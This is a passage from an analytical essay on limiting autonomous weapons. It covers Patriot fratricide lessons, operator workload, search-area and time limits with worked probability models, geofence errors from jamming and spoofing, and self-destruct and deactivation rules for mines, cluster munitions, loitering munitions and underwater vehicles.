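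Hawley also wants designers to give operators more ways to influence an automated engagement. Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. If operators could leave it automatic for ballistic missiles but require approval for anything that might be an aircraft, they would less often have to choose between trusting the computer completely and doing without it. But each additional mode is another thing operators can forget under pressure, as the F/A-18 case shows. The false track in that case was also identified as a ballistic missile, so this division would not have saved White.

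### Training for the cases that go wrong

Before 2003, Patriot training consisted largely of what the Army's own board called rote drills. The Army considered crews ready once they could carry out procedures correctly. Hawley recommends training on hard cases instead, in which the computer is sometimes wrong and trainees have to work out when to believe it. He argues that automation does not reduce the need for expertise and often increases it, because the operator has to take over in the situations that are too difficult for the machine.

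The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, taught operators to question the system's classifications, and introduced further checks before a battery could fire. Hawley reported in 2017 that it had not made the courses much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. These results are discouraging, but they do not show whether his proposals would work, because the Army had not adopted most of them. Simulator training is also limited to the surprises that instructors think of.

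The quickest remedy in 2003, after the second shootdown, was for the Air Force to bar Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. There were no more accidents, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. He thinks the order took Patriot out of the war and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

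Reducing the number of systems per operator is the remedy with the simplest logic. Suppose an operator supervises several armed drones, each of which finds a possible target about once an hour, at random times, and that she needs 30 seconds to check each one. With five drones, the chance that another target turns up while she is checking the first is about 4 per cent. With twenty drones it is about 15 per cent, and with sixty it is nearly 40 per cent. (The formula is 1 − e^(−nt), where n is the number of targets per hour and t is the checking time in hours.)

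Real targets appear in clusters rather than at random times. When a column of vehicles comes over a hill, ten drones may report it within a few seconds, so even a small group can overwhelm a supervisor when she is most needed. If each drone waits for her approval, attacks will be delayed and some targets may be lost. If each attacks unless she objects, the drones will strike some targets she has not examined. A fixed ratio of drones to operators is therefore a crude safeguard. It would be better to limit how many attacks can be pending at once and make the remaining drones hold off until the operator has caught up.

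A lower ratio also cannot fix what went wrong with Patriot. The crew that faced the Tornado had only one target to assess, and they misjudged it because they lacked information and had learned to trust the computer.

### Whether the person who decides is still judging

Schwarz's broader argument applies even to weapons that cannot attack without a person's decision. In her view, AI systems shape what their users notice, which options they consider and how long they think. Drawing on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, she holds that people exercise moral agency over an act only if they see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee what may follow, and reach the decision by a process that is their own. Schwarz thinks speed, opaque software and trust in computers weaken these conditions until the person is little more than a component of the system.

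One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. The software presents a list of "objects of interest", and the operator chooses among them. This puts it at level two on the scale Amoroso and Tamburrini use, a level they would accept as a default. If Schwarz is right, the scale overstates how much control the operator of such a system has. An operator working quickly through a list may never ask what the software left off it, or whether to attack at all.

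Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, argues by contrast that no weapon is autonomous without limits, and that these limits make human control possible. People activate the weapon and set the parameters of its targets. Choosing targets for an air campaign can involve hundreds of people over several months, and he sees no reason why AI should take over that whole process. He is right that a discussion confined to the final operator leaves out most of the people involved. But Patriot also had such limits. People had written its criteria for classifying missiles and switched it to automatic mode, and this did not help the crew recognise a Tornado aircraft.

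Schwarz overstates her case when she writes that decisions are "invariably skewed" towards the machine. Patriot's commanders stopped trusting the system after the first shootdown, and Hawley warns of operators who trust automation too little and hold it back when many missiles are arriving at once. People can also make serious mistakes when they disregard the computer. The computer aboard the *Vincennes* had the aircraft's correct altitude, and 290 people might have lived if the crew had believed it.

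Her argument is more persuasive as a warning about how to interpret records. A report that a person approved every strike does not show that anyone exercised judgement. Operators who accept 99 per cent of the software's suggestions may still be exercising judgement, because the suggestions may be good. An army could test this by slipping known errors into exercises without telling the operators and counting how many they reject.

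## How limits on area, time and movement reduce the risk

A weapon that searches a small area for a few minutes has little opportunity to make mistakes, even if its software is unreliable and its operator has stopped paying attention. The surroundings also have less time to change after the commander has assessed them.

### Why information about a place goes out of date

Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs a missile launcher on a truck, which then drives away at 40 km/h. After six minutes, the truck could be anywhere within 4 km of where it was, a circle of about 50 km². After 30 minutes, the circle covers about 1,260 km². The area grows with the square of the time, so a delay five times as long makes it 25 times as large. Roads and rivers make the real area smaller, but the buses and ambulances in the photograph can move too.

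Distance adds to the delay. If a munition flies at 100 km/h and its crew launches it from 50 km away, the photograph is at least half an hour old when the search begins. An army also usually knows less about a distant district than about the ground in front of its own troops.

According to a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020), a commander's judgement about proportionality rests on planning assumptions, and the lawfulness of the attack depends on whether those assumptions remain valid. A warship will still be a military objective tomorrow, but a house stops being one once enemy soldiers no longer use it. Letting a weapon search for several hours might therefore be acceptable for warships on the open sea but far too long for houses.

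A mobile weapon needs tighter limits than a fixed one because it keeps moving into new surroundings. The crew of a fixed gun can learn the local flight paths and notice when they change. A munition that crosses a district passes over farms and crossroads that nobody has studied as closely. SIPRI calls limits on area and time critical for mobile weapons, but says they may not be enough on their own.

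The ICRC wants limits on duration, area and scale partly so that people can exercise judgement over a specific attack. A commander with recent pictures of 10 km² of farmland can consider what a munition might hit there. If the area is several hundred square kilometres, she can only judge the district in general.

### From area and time to wrongful attacks

Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out how a munition's mistakes depend on the size of its search. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, multiplied the density of objects that could fool a munition by the chance that it attacks one when it meets it. This gives the number of false attacks per square kilometre. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, wrote the area as the munition's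 speed times the width of the strip its sensor covers times the duration of the search. Put together, the relation is:

expected wrongful engagements = speed × sensor width × search time × density of objects that could be mistaken for targets × chance of mistaking one

In an invented example, a munition flies at 100 km/h with a sensor that covers a strip 1 km wide, so it searches 50 km² in 30 minutes. If there are two tractors or similar objects per square kilometre, it passes 100 of them. If it mistakes 0.5 per cent of them for targets, the expected number of wrongful engagements is 0.5. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent, if no true target ends the search first. In six minutes, the same munition searches 10 km² and passes 20 such objects, so the expected number falls to 0.1 and the chance of at least one falls to about 10 per cent.

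A munition that destroys itself when it strikes can make at most one wrongful attack. It would make an average of 0.5 mistakes if it reported targets without attacking them, but its expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.39. A drone with several missiles could come close to 0.5.

Because the factors multiply, cutting the search time by four fifths helps as much as cutting the error rate by four fifths. The shorter time is much easier to guarantee, because setting a timer to six minutes instead of 30 does not require the trials needed to show a lower error rate. By the rule of three, testers need about 600 error-free trials to show that an error rate is below 0.5 per cent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent.

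The risk also depends on whether the enemy is still there. Suppose the 50 km² contains a single real target, which the munition recognises 80 per cent of the time. Kish and colleagues' formulas then give a 63 per cent chance that it attacks the target and a 25 per cent chance that it attacks something else. If the target has already left, the chance of attacking something else rises to 39 per cent, because only a mistaken attack or the time limit can then end the search. Out-of-date information therefore makes a searching munition more dangerous even if the number of civilians in the area has not changed.

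### Where the calculation goes wrong

The density of objects varies a great deal from place to place. Jacques notes that a munition looking for a Scud launcher in the desert would make far fewer false attacks per square kilometre than one looking for a command van around a highway junction. Objects can also cluster within an area, so the position of the boundary can matter more than its length. If all 100 tractors in the example are at a fair in one small town, shrinking the search from 50 to 10 km² does not change the expected number of mistakes if the town is inside the new boundary, but removes the risk if it is outside.

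Kish and colleagues' formulas allow the density to change during the flight, but planners have to supply the figures. According to the paper, they would get these from intelligence about the enemy's forces and from the sensor's specification. Those sources might be enough to estimate the number of enemy trucks and decoys, but they would be of little help in estimating the number of tractors or school buses.

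The 39 per cent calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. In Jacques's example, a munition attacks 5 per cent of one type of harmless object, 10 per cent of another and 20 per cent of a third. With the mix of objects he assumes, the average is 10 per cent. But if one munition has mistaken an object for a target, the chance that a second munition will do the same rises to 14.5 per cent, because the object probably belongs to a type that is easy to mistake for a target. Snow or an unfamiliar background could link the mistakes much more closely than in this example.

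The relation also doesn't fit a circling munition well, because the munition covers the same ground repeatedly. The area searched stops growing, but new vehicles keep entering it. Each pass also gives the sensor a new angle on the vehicles already there, so the software might mistake a tractor for a tank on the third pass after ruling it out on the first.

Finally, the relation measures mistakes rather than harm, so it is more useful for comparing limits than for predicting casualties. A munition may hit a haystack by mistake and hurt nobody, or correctly hit a radar on a clinic's roof and kill patients.

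### Geofences and wrong positions

A geofence is a boundary stored in the weapon. The weapon's computer repeatedly compares the weapon's estimated position with the boundary, and if that position is outside, the computer blocks any attack and might turn the weapon back. The geofence has to apply to the target's position as well as the weapon's, because a sensor that covers a strip 1 km wide can detect targets up to 500 metres outside the boundary while the weapon is still inside.

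Most drones estimate their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or spoof, as WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) explains. Jamming drowns out the signals with a strong transmission on the same frequencies, so the receiver can't calculate its position. Spoofing sends false signals that imitate the satellites', so the receiver calculates the wrong position.

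A drone can keep navigating when its satellite signal is jammed. Inertial sensors measure its acceleration and turns, and its computer adds these up to estimate how far the drone has moved since its last known position, but small errors add up too. A cheaper drone might rely on a compass and an airspeed sensor, which cannot detect a steady wind. An unmeasured crosswind of 10 km/h would carry it 1 km sideways in six minutes and 5 km in half an hour, so a time limit also helps to keep the geofence accurate. Some drones can compare camera pictures with a stored map, but this works badly over open water or fresh snow.

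Spoofing is worse because every check may still appear to pass. If false signals shift the munition's estimated position by 5 km, the fence shifts by the same distance, and the munition may search a town while its calculated position is over the battlefield. The enemy could also protect itself by making the munition calculate that it is outside the fence when it is inside.

Ukraine's long-range drones show how far off course such weapons can go. Early on 25 March 2026, a drone that probably carried explosives hit the chimney of a power station at Auvere in Estonia, less than 50 km from a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking. Drones also came down in Latvia and Lithuania within about two days. According to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026), officials and analysts thought Russian jamming and spoofing were a likely cause. Long flights magnify small errors.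 Some of the drones' targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, and over that distance a one-degree error in course puts a drone about 17 km off.

Ukrainian officials told reporters that Russia redirects Ukrainian drones on purpose, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*. The diversions could also be a side effect of Russia's efforts to protect its ports. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that Estonia's defence minister also thought the routes might have been set wrongly. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace on one night in November.

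The minister compared the 39 incursions with the thousands of drones that had attacked Russian targets near Estonia. On those figures, fewer than 2 per cent of the drones strayed into Estonia. Others strayed into other countries, and some may have gone undetected because Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. The drones were apparently flying to fixed destinations, so the incursions are not evidence about target recognition, and the drones may not have carried geofences. But a searching munition with the same navigation would have strayed just as far and continued searching for targets.

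Designers can reduce the danger by making the weapon suspend attacks when its satellite position does not match its inertial one. They can also allow for error by drawing the fence inside the area the commander has approved, but the usable area shrinks quickly as the possible error grows. If the approved area is a rectangle of 5 by 10 km and the position may be wrong by 1 km, a safe fence encloses only 3 by 8 km, less than half the area. If the error could be 2.5 km, no safe fence is possible.

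A no-strike list excludes particular sites from the area where a weapon may attack. SIPRI suggests marking schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be. The list is unreliable whenever the weapon's position estimate is wrong, and it cannot protect a clinic that moved into a cellar after the list was compiled.

### Fuel, clocks and caps

A munition that has run out of fuel can't keep searching, whatever its software does. Endurance is therefore a dependable limit, but usually a loose one, because buyers want munitions that can fly for hours. Crews can load less fuel, but a headwind may then bring the munition down before it reaches the search area, and a tailwind may carry it further than they intended.

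A timer can set a tighter limit, and jamming does not affect it if the weapon has its own clock. A timer that relies on satellites is less safe, because a spoofer can falsify the time signal as well. Designers also have to decide when the countdown begins. If it starts at launch, the munition may use up most of its time on the way to the search area. If it starts when the munition gets there, the timer again depends on the position estimate. Designers must separately decide what the munition should do when the time runs out, for example destroy itself or fly back.

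A cap on engagements limits how many attacks a weapon may make before a person authorises more. An expendable munition can attack only once, while a drone with four missiles has its cap set in software. In the 30-minute example, a cap of one would reduce the drone's expected wrongful attacks only from about 0.5 to 0.39, because a second mistake is fairly unlikely anyway. Caps matter most when this calculation is wrong. For example, if a change in the weather makes the software mistake every tractor for a tank, a drone without a cap will probably fire all four missiles.

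Even if each munition is capped at one attack, a group of twenty can make twenty attacks, so limiting the group further requires a cap on its total. If that cap relies on the munitions sending one another radio messages about what they have attacked, jamming may block the messages, and a munition that receives none may calculate that the group still has attacks left. It is safer to divide the cap among the munitions before launch and let each one attack only if it has a share. SIPRI says that users should know how many munitions a weapon can deliver in an attack, which is difficult if the number depends on whether radio messages get through.

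A narrower target profile reduces the number of objects the munition could mistake for targets, but this limit is only as reliable as the recognition software. It also fails when civilians use the same kind of object as the enemy. SIPRI is especially concerned about target profiles that cover vehicles that both use, unless the weapon's users can reliably keep civilian vehicles out of the area.

### A gun, a loitering munition and an underwater vehicle

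A fixed gun sweeps no ground, so its exposure depends on how many objects pass by while it is switched on. The relation does not apply here, because a speed of zero would always give zero wrongful engagements. Suppose two friendly or civilian aircraft fly past an air defence gun every hour, and it would mistake 0.5 per cent of them for missiles. If the crew leaves it in automatic mode all day, the expected number of wrongful engagements is 0.24 a day. If they switch it on only for ten minutes during an attack, the number falls below 0.002.

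The crew can often reduce civilian traffic as well. SIPRI describes how armed forces warn civilian aircraft and ships by radio to stay out of an area while an air defence system is active. On land they may put up fences, but signs and fences failed to protect civilians from anti-personnel mines, which many states banned in a 1997 treaty. A weapon that stays in one place still needs a time limit. A mine, for example, can stay dangerous for decades.

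Armies have not treated a fixed position as enough reason to let a weapon fire by itself. In 2020, SIPRI found that robotic guns guarding land positions switched to human control once they detected a target, while some air defence systems could fire by themselves. The difference probably has more to do with what comes near each weapon than with whether it stays in one place. Few other things behave like an incoming missile, but a person approaching a fence might be a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender.

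A loitering munition can cover 100 km² in an hour at the speed and sensor width in the example. Its crew can't fence off an area behind enemy lines, and may have no way to warn the people there. They have to rely on the limits built into the munition and on choosing a suitable place to use it.

An underwater vehicle moves slowly through places with few objects, but it can search for weeks. At 5 km/h, with a sonar that covers a strip 2 km wide, it would search 7,200 km² in 30 days. If there were one civilian vessel per 100 km² and the vehicle mistook 0.5 per cent of these vessels for targets, the expected number of wrongful engagements would be 0.36, not much less than for the half-hour flight over farmland. These figures are invented too, but they show that a long search can cancel out the advantage of a sea with few vessels.

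Navigation is also harder under water because satellite signals do not reach far below the surface. An unmeasured current of 0.1 km/h would carry the vehicle 72 km in a month. The vehicle can surface to correct its position, but this may reveal it to the enemy. UNIDIR thought time limits would suit long missions at sea, where communication is difficult or impossible. They seem more useful there than a geofence by itself, because a clock can run for a month with very little error.

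### What tight limits cost an army

An army uses a searching weapon because it doesn't know exactly where the target is. Critics can therefore say that a munition limited to searching 10 km² for six minutes has lost most of its advantage over a missile aimed at a known position. The objection is serious, and the earlier example partly supports it. The table is again based on the assumptions that one real target is somewhere in the 50 km² and that a munition recognises it 80 per cent of the time.

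| Search | Chance of attacking the target | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|
| One munition searches all 50 km² | 63% | 25% |
| One munition searches 10 km² picked at random | 15% | 9% |
| Five munitions search 10 km² each | 76% | 37% |
| One munition searches the 10 km² where scouts have placed the target | 76% | 6% |

Limiting the munition to a randomly chosen 10 km² makes a wrongful attack less likely, but it also makes the munition nearly useless. If the army then sends five munitions to cover the whole area, each stays within the limit, but the total risk is higher than if it had sent one munition without the limit. When one of the five finds the target, the other four keep searching unless someone can call them off. A limit on each munition therefore does little to reduce the risk if the army can launch as many as it likes, which is a good reason to limit the scale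 of an attack as well as its area and duration.

The last row best answers the objection. When scouts can narrow down the target's position, a small search area makes the munition safer and more effective, because a munition that strikes a tractor cannot then strike the target. According to Jacques, earlier analyses found that the rate of false attacks was the most important factor in the success of such munitions. In his own model of a 50 km² search, success begins to fall rapidly once that rate passes 0.01 per square kilometre, which is the rate in the example.

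Armies can also use a stricter sensor setting instead of a smaller area. In one of Kish and colleagues' examples, the best setting for finding the target gives a 53.5 per cent chance of attacking it and a 31.8 per cent chance of a false attack. Limiting the chance of a false attack to 20 per cent reduces the chance of attacking the target to 48.3 per cent. This prevents more than a third of the false attacks but loses about a tenth of the successful ones. The model assumes a particular relation between the two kinds of error, so the trade-off may be worse with real sensors.

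A time limit can increase the risk of mistaken attacks near the end of a flight if the sensor's strictness is allowed to vary. In the same paper, the researchers let it vary and sought only to maximise attacks on the target. The best strategy was to become less strict as time ran out. By the end, the munition would attack any candidate it met, because it was about to expire and waiting had no further benefit. The researchers call this a "go for broke" tactic. Designers who add a timer should therefore prevent the sensor from becoming less strict near the end. This would reduce performance only slightly, because varying the strictness improved the results by at most 3.4 per cent in their example.

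Requiring a second munition to confirm each target can help too. In Jacques's simulations, this raised the chance of success from 14 to 38 per cent in one case with many false attacks, but slightly reduced it in another with few false attacks and powerful warheads. He assumed that the two munitions made mistakes independently, though he acknowledged that this isn't strictly true.

These limits don't help much when the target is at an unknown location in a city. A limit tight enough to protect the residents may leave almost no chance of finding the target. In that case, the army has to use another weapon or let the target go. SIPRI concludes that where targets are among civilians, commanders cannot rely on planning assumptions alone and need real-time supervision as well as limits on area and time.

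The military reasons for restraint also weaken as munitions become cheaper. An army with a few expensive munitions has reason to keep searches short and well informed, because it doesn't want to waste them on tractors. An army with thousands of cheap ones can afford to waste many of them, but each mistaken strike on a tractor is just as dangerous to the people in it.

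## How a weapon can be made harmless when its time is up

A munition still contains explosives after a timer ends its search. If nobody can call it back, its designers have to decide beforehand what will happen to those explosives. Governments have made rules about this for mines and torpedoes since 1907. These rules have become more relevant to autonomous weapons now that the ICRC would accept some weapons that nobody can stop, provided they can destroy or disable themselves.

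### Exploding, switching off and running down

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the CCW's revised protocol on land mines and booby traps, defines three mechanisms. Self-destruction destroys the munition, normally by exploding it. Self-neutralisation makes it inoperable but leaves it intact, for example by opening a switch in the firing circuit. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable because a component it needs, such as a battery, has permanently run out.

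Self-destruction leaves the least behind, but it requires a clock to keep running and send a signal at the right time, and then a detonator to set off the main charge. If any part fails, the munition may stay dangerous for years. Self-neutralisation has the same weakness, since a switch can stick. Self-deactivation doesn't need any device to act, because every battery eventually runs down, and a mine that needs an electric current to fire is then inert. Many faults, such as a short circuit, would only drain the battery sooner.

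Letting a battery run down disarms a weapon only if its fuze needs electricity. In many fuzes, the force of impact drives a pin into a sensitive detonator, so a flat battery would not disarm them. The method is also slow and imprecise, because the battery has to outlast the weapon's mission with some margin. Designers therefore tend to use it as a backup. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes American mines that aircraft or artillery scatter over the ground. Most have timers that explode them after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If the timer fails, the battery should be dead within 120 days of the mine's use.

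If a mine's self-destruct timer and detonator run on the same battery and that battery dies early, the mine won't destroy itself, but it also can't explode under a passing truck.

### Drifting mines and torpedoes that miss

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 deals mainly with contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. An anchored mine may stay live, but it must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

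An anchored mine endangers ships in one area, and a navy can tell shipowners where that is. A mine drifting in a current of 2 km/h travels more than 300 km in a week, so a warning about where it started soon becomes useless. A torpedo that misses and stays afloat poses much the same danger. The convention lets designers choose how to make these weapons harmless. For example, a plug that dissolves in seawater can let a mine flood and sink. This is close to self-deactivation because it doesn't depend on a working clock or switch.

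The rules for anchored mines are weaker. States must do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. States without suitable mines promised to convert their stocks as soon as possible, with no deadline.

The 1907 Hague convention on sea mines applies only if every state in the war has joined it. According to the legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. It also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which detect a ship without touching it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII* nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law on sea mines. The convention is therefore better evidence of what governments thought reasonable than of how well mechanisms for making mines harmless work at sea.

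### What the 1996 standard allows

Amended Protocol II limits how many anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance by aircraft, artillery or rockets may still work after a set time. Designers must ensure that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a self-deactivating backup, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

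Suppose an aircraft scatters 1,000 such mines and all of them arm. Up to 100 may still be there after 30 days. By day 120, at most one may still work, so if 100 did survive, the backup must have disabled at least 99 of them. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the calculation is:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

A backup that fails 1 per cent of the time is therefore good enough. If the self-destruct device failed in only 1 per cent of mines, ten in every 1,000 would survive, and the backup could fail 10 per cent of the time.

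The standard allows all 100 surviving mines to stay live for most of the time between day 30 and day 120. After that, the 99 disabled mines still contain explosives, and a deminer who cannot tell which one is live has to treat all 100 as live. The limits also apply only to "activated" mines, so mines that fail to arm properly are not covered, even though they may still be dangerous to handle.

By the rule of three, a direct test would need about 3,000 armed mines, with none still working at 120 days, to show that no more than one in 1,000 still works. Testing the backup separately is easier, because about 300 tests without a failure would support a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent. But multiplying the failure rates of the self-destruct mechanism and the backup is justified only if mines that fail to self-destruct are no more likely than others to have a bad backup.

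Anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance need a self-destruct or self-neutralising device and a self-deactivating backup only "to the extent feasible". Anti-personnel mines laid by hand are exempt from the limits if soldiers fence off the area, watch it and clear the mines before they leave. These exceptions matter more now that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million. Even if all of them met the standard for scattered mines, which allows one in 1,000 to stay live, almost 15,000 could remain live.

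### What clearance teams found

The US military claims that its scatterable mines do far better than the protocol requires. According to GAO, it says that self-destruction is 99.99 per cent reliable and the battery backup more than 99.999 per cent reliable. The American services reported using about 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War. *Lessons learned using landmines in war with Iraq*, by the American watchdog group POGO, calculates that about 12 should have failed to self-destruct.

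A contractor who cleared part of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported a very large number of duds from American mines and cluster munitions. The Department of Defense (2002) disputed the contractor's data and said GAO's draft report contained factual inaccuracies. GAO replied that the department had offered no data against the contractor's main finding. The finding makes the claim of 99.99 per cent hard to believe, but it doesn't establish a failure rate for the mines. POGO also cites government studies that found dud rates of 7 per cent and over 10 per cent for artillery-delivered mines. A 7 per cent failure to self-destruct would meet the protocol's first limit, although it is 700 times the rate the military claimed. But aircraft delivered almost all the mines used in 1991, so the artillery figures may not apply to them.

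Field evidence is better for the M85, an Israeli bomblet that artillery shells release in batches of 49. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined sites in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled in 2006. They counted the shells that had opened normally, multiplied by 49 to get the number of bomblets, and counted the duds. At the three sites with enough evidence, the failure rates were at least 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent. Manufacturers and several governments had claimed less than 1 per cent, and British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 had assumed 0.74 per cent.

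The samples are small. Together the three sites had 42 duds from about 392 bomblets, and one site had only six duds from a single shell. But at a rate of 0.74 per cent, 392 bomblets should have left about three duds. The researchers also learned of the sites because someone had found duds there, which biases the result upwards. If the true rate were 1 per cent, about 61 per cent of shells would leave no duds, and counting only the other shells would raise the apparent rate to about 2.6 per cent. That is still far below the rate the researchers found. They also excluded shells that had failed to open properly, and including those would have raised the rate.

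The M85 failed so often partly because its backup, a self-destruct device, was not really separate from the impact fuze. As the bomblet falls, a ribbon unscrews a pin, and the spin from the shell moves the detonator into place. This movement also lights a slow-burning charge, which should fire the detonator after 15 seconds if the impact has not. If the bomblet is damaged and never finishes arming, neither can work. Both also use the same detonator, so a faulty one disables both. Tests on hard ground had hidden some of this because the impact fuze usually worked there and the self-destruct device was rarely needed.

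The M85 was also supposed to fail safe. If its moving part stopped halfway, a pin should have locked it and neutralised the bomblet. But King and colleagues report tests in which rough handling restarted the process and led to an explosion. A mechanism that rough handling can undo offers much less protection than the "irreversible exhaustion" in the protocol's definition of self-deactivation.

Counting only armed duds is misleading. *Dangerous dud rate*, a paper by the mine-clearing charity Norwegian People's Aid, gives the example of 5,000 bomblets that leave 350 duds, of which 35 are armed. The failure rate is 7 per cent, but a manufacturer could advertise a "dangerous dud rate" of 0.7 per cent. In April 2007, a woman in the Lebanese village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 bomblet while gardening.

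Older bomblets without self-destruct devices failed more often. Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* estimates from the charity's clearance work that at least 20 per cent of the American M42 and M46 types fail. Clearance experts quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* put the average failure rate for many of the submunitions Israel used there at 25 per cent. King and colleagues warn against crediting the whole difference to self-destruction, because the M85 was also newer and better made. Conditions also affect failure rates. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) records a 23 per cent dud rate for rockets cooled to −25°F (about −32°C) in testing, and warns that rates in combat may differ from those in acceptance tests.

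At the rate in the three Lebanese samples, 1,000 M85s would leave about 107 duds. This is close to the 100 in every 1,000 mines that Amended Protocol II allows to survive self-destruction, but the M85 has no battery to run down afterwards, so its duds stay dangerous until someone removes them or sets them off. Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that campaigns to keep cluster munitions banned, says in *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) that no newer cluster munition meaningfully changes these findings. The charity has a stake in that judgement, but governments that claim otherwise should be able to produce results from combat.

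### Features instead of a failure rate

During the negotiations on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, some governments wanted to exempt bomblets that could self-destruct or had a failure rate below about 1 per cent. King and colleagues argued that nobody could verify such a rate. The final treaty, adopted in 2008, sets no permitted failure rate. It exempts only weapons with all five features that British law reproduces in *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010). The weapon must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and designed to detect and engage a single target object. Each submunition must also have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

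The treaty's conditions avoid several of the M85's problems. A weapon must carry fewer than ten submunitions, so it can't leave dozens of duds. A child is also less likely to pick up a submunition that weighs four kilograms. An electronic fuze can depend on a battery, unlike the M85's mechanical one. But the treaty does not specify how reliable the two electronic features must be or how soon they must work.

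The exemption covers weapons that find their own targets. The CBU-105 has too many target-seeking munitions (40) to qualify, but a similar weapon with two larger ones could. For such weapons, governments set a low limit on the number of munitions and accepted mechanisms that end the danger, without requiring that anyone be able to stop the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 member states, after Lithuania's withdrawal took effect in March 2025.

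Even mechanisms that always made cluster munitions harmless on time would not have prevented most of the casualties recorded in 2025. According to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people that year, 946 in new attacks and 117 from remnants.

### Loitering munitions

The torpedo rule is the closest precedent for a loitering munition, because a torpedo also travels and may miss. A munition could become harmless when its search time ends or when it dives without exploding. The 1996 time limits are less suitable, because thirty days may be reasonable for a minefield but is far too long for a munition that searches for half an hour.

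Loitering munitions are easier to deal with than bomblets because there are fewer of them. Norwegian People's Aid compares 500 missiles with single warheads to 500 that each carry 950 submunitions. If 10 per cent fail, the single warheads leave 50 duds and the submunitions leave 47,500. An army could launch thousands of loitering munitions before it left as many duds as a few dozen of the cluster missiles.

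The harder problem is where the munition will be when its time runs out. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions and 40 find no target. If those 40 only just meet the 1996 percentages, 36 explode when their time is up and four come down intact, with less than a 5 per cent chance that the backup fails in any of the four. That is a good result for deminers, but the 36 explosions may happen in places that no commander has chosen.

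King and colleagues say that fragments from an M85 bomblet are likely to be lethal within 10 to 12 metres. A circle with a radius of 12 metres covers about 450 square metres. If people were spread evenly in the open, it would contain about two people in a town with 5,000 inhabitants per square kilometre. In countryside with 20 inhabitants per square kilometre, about one such circle in a hundred would contain a person. Walls would protect many of the townspeople, but a loitering munition usually has a much larger warhead than the M85, which contains 44 grams of explosive.

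Mines pose this danger even when the timer works. In March 2026, photographs from near Shiraz in Iran appeared to show American Gator anti-tank mines in residential areas, according to Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* (2026), which relied on the investigative group Bellingcat. Such mines may explode by themselves hours, days or weeks after they land. Iranian reports said a man died after picking one up near his car. The American role was unconfirmed, and an annual report on mines later that year still said only that the United States had "possibly" used them.

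Designers could program the munition to fly to an empty field and explode there, but if an enemy has fed it a false position, it may pick the wrong field. They could also make it disable its fuze and come down unexploded. Over a town this is probably safer, although the wreck could still kill someone it landed on. But it also leaves a warhead that children may find or an enemy may reuse. Amended Protocol II requires armies to record the estimated location of mines they deliver from a distance, but the landing site of a munition without a data link may be unknown.

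A battery that powers both the motor and the fuze would help make a munition harmless if it flew until the battery was empty, but much less if it crashed two minutes after launch with the battery nearly full. In that case, the fuze would need its own circuit to drain the remaining power, preferably one that does so unless something actively prevents it.

### Underwater vehicles

Self-destruction is easier to accept at sea, where an explosion is less likely to harm a bystander, provided the vehicle is away from ships, cables and harbours. If the fuze is disabled instead, the vehicle also has to sink, because a floating one may drift into shipping lanes or wash up on a beach. Sinking it leaves explosives on the seabed, where fishing nets may catch them.

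The existing treaties fit these vehicles badly. Amended Protocol II excludes anti-ship mines at sea. Hague Convention VIII might cover a vehicle that rams its target, if lawyers counted it as a torpedo, but the vehicle would then have to become harmless only after it missed, and it could search for a month before that. The convention's one-hour rule for unanchored mines would be much stricter, but the hour starts only when control ends. People who think control requires the ability to intervene would start it when the vehicle loses contact with its operator, while those who think control can be settled before launch might say the programmed vehicle remains under control for the whole month. This question hardly arose when the convention was written in 1907, because a contact mine had no program to follow after the crew that laid it had left.

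## Whether a weapon can be aborted or retargeted after launch

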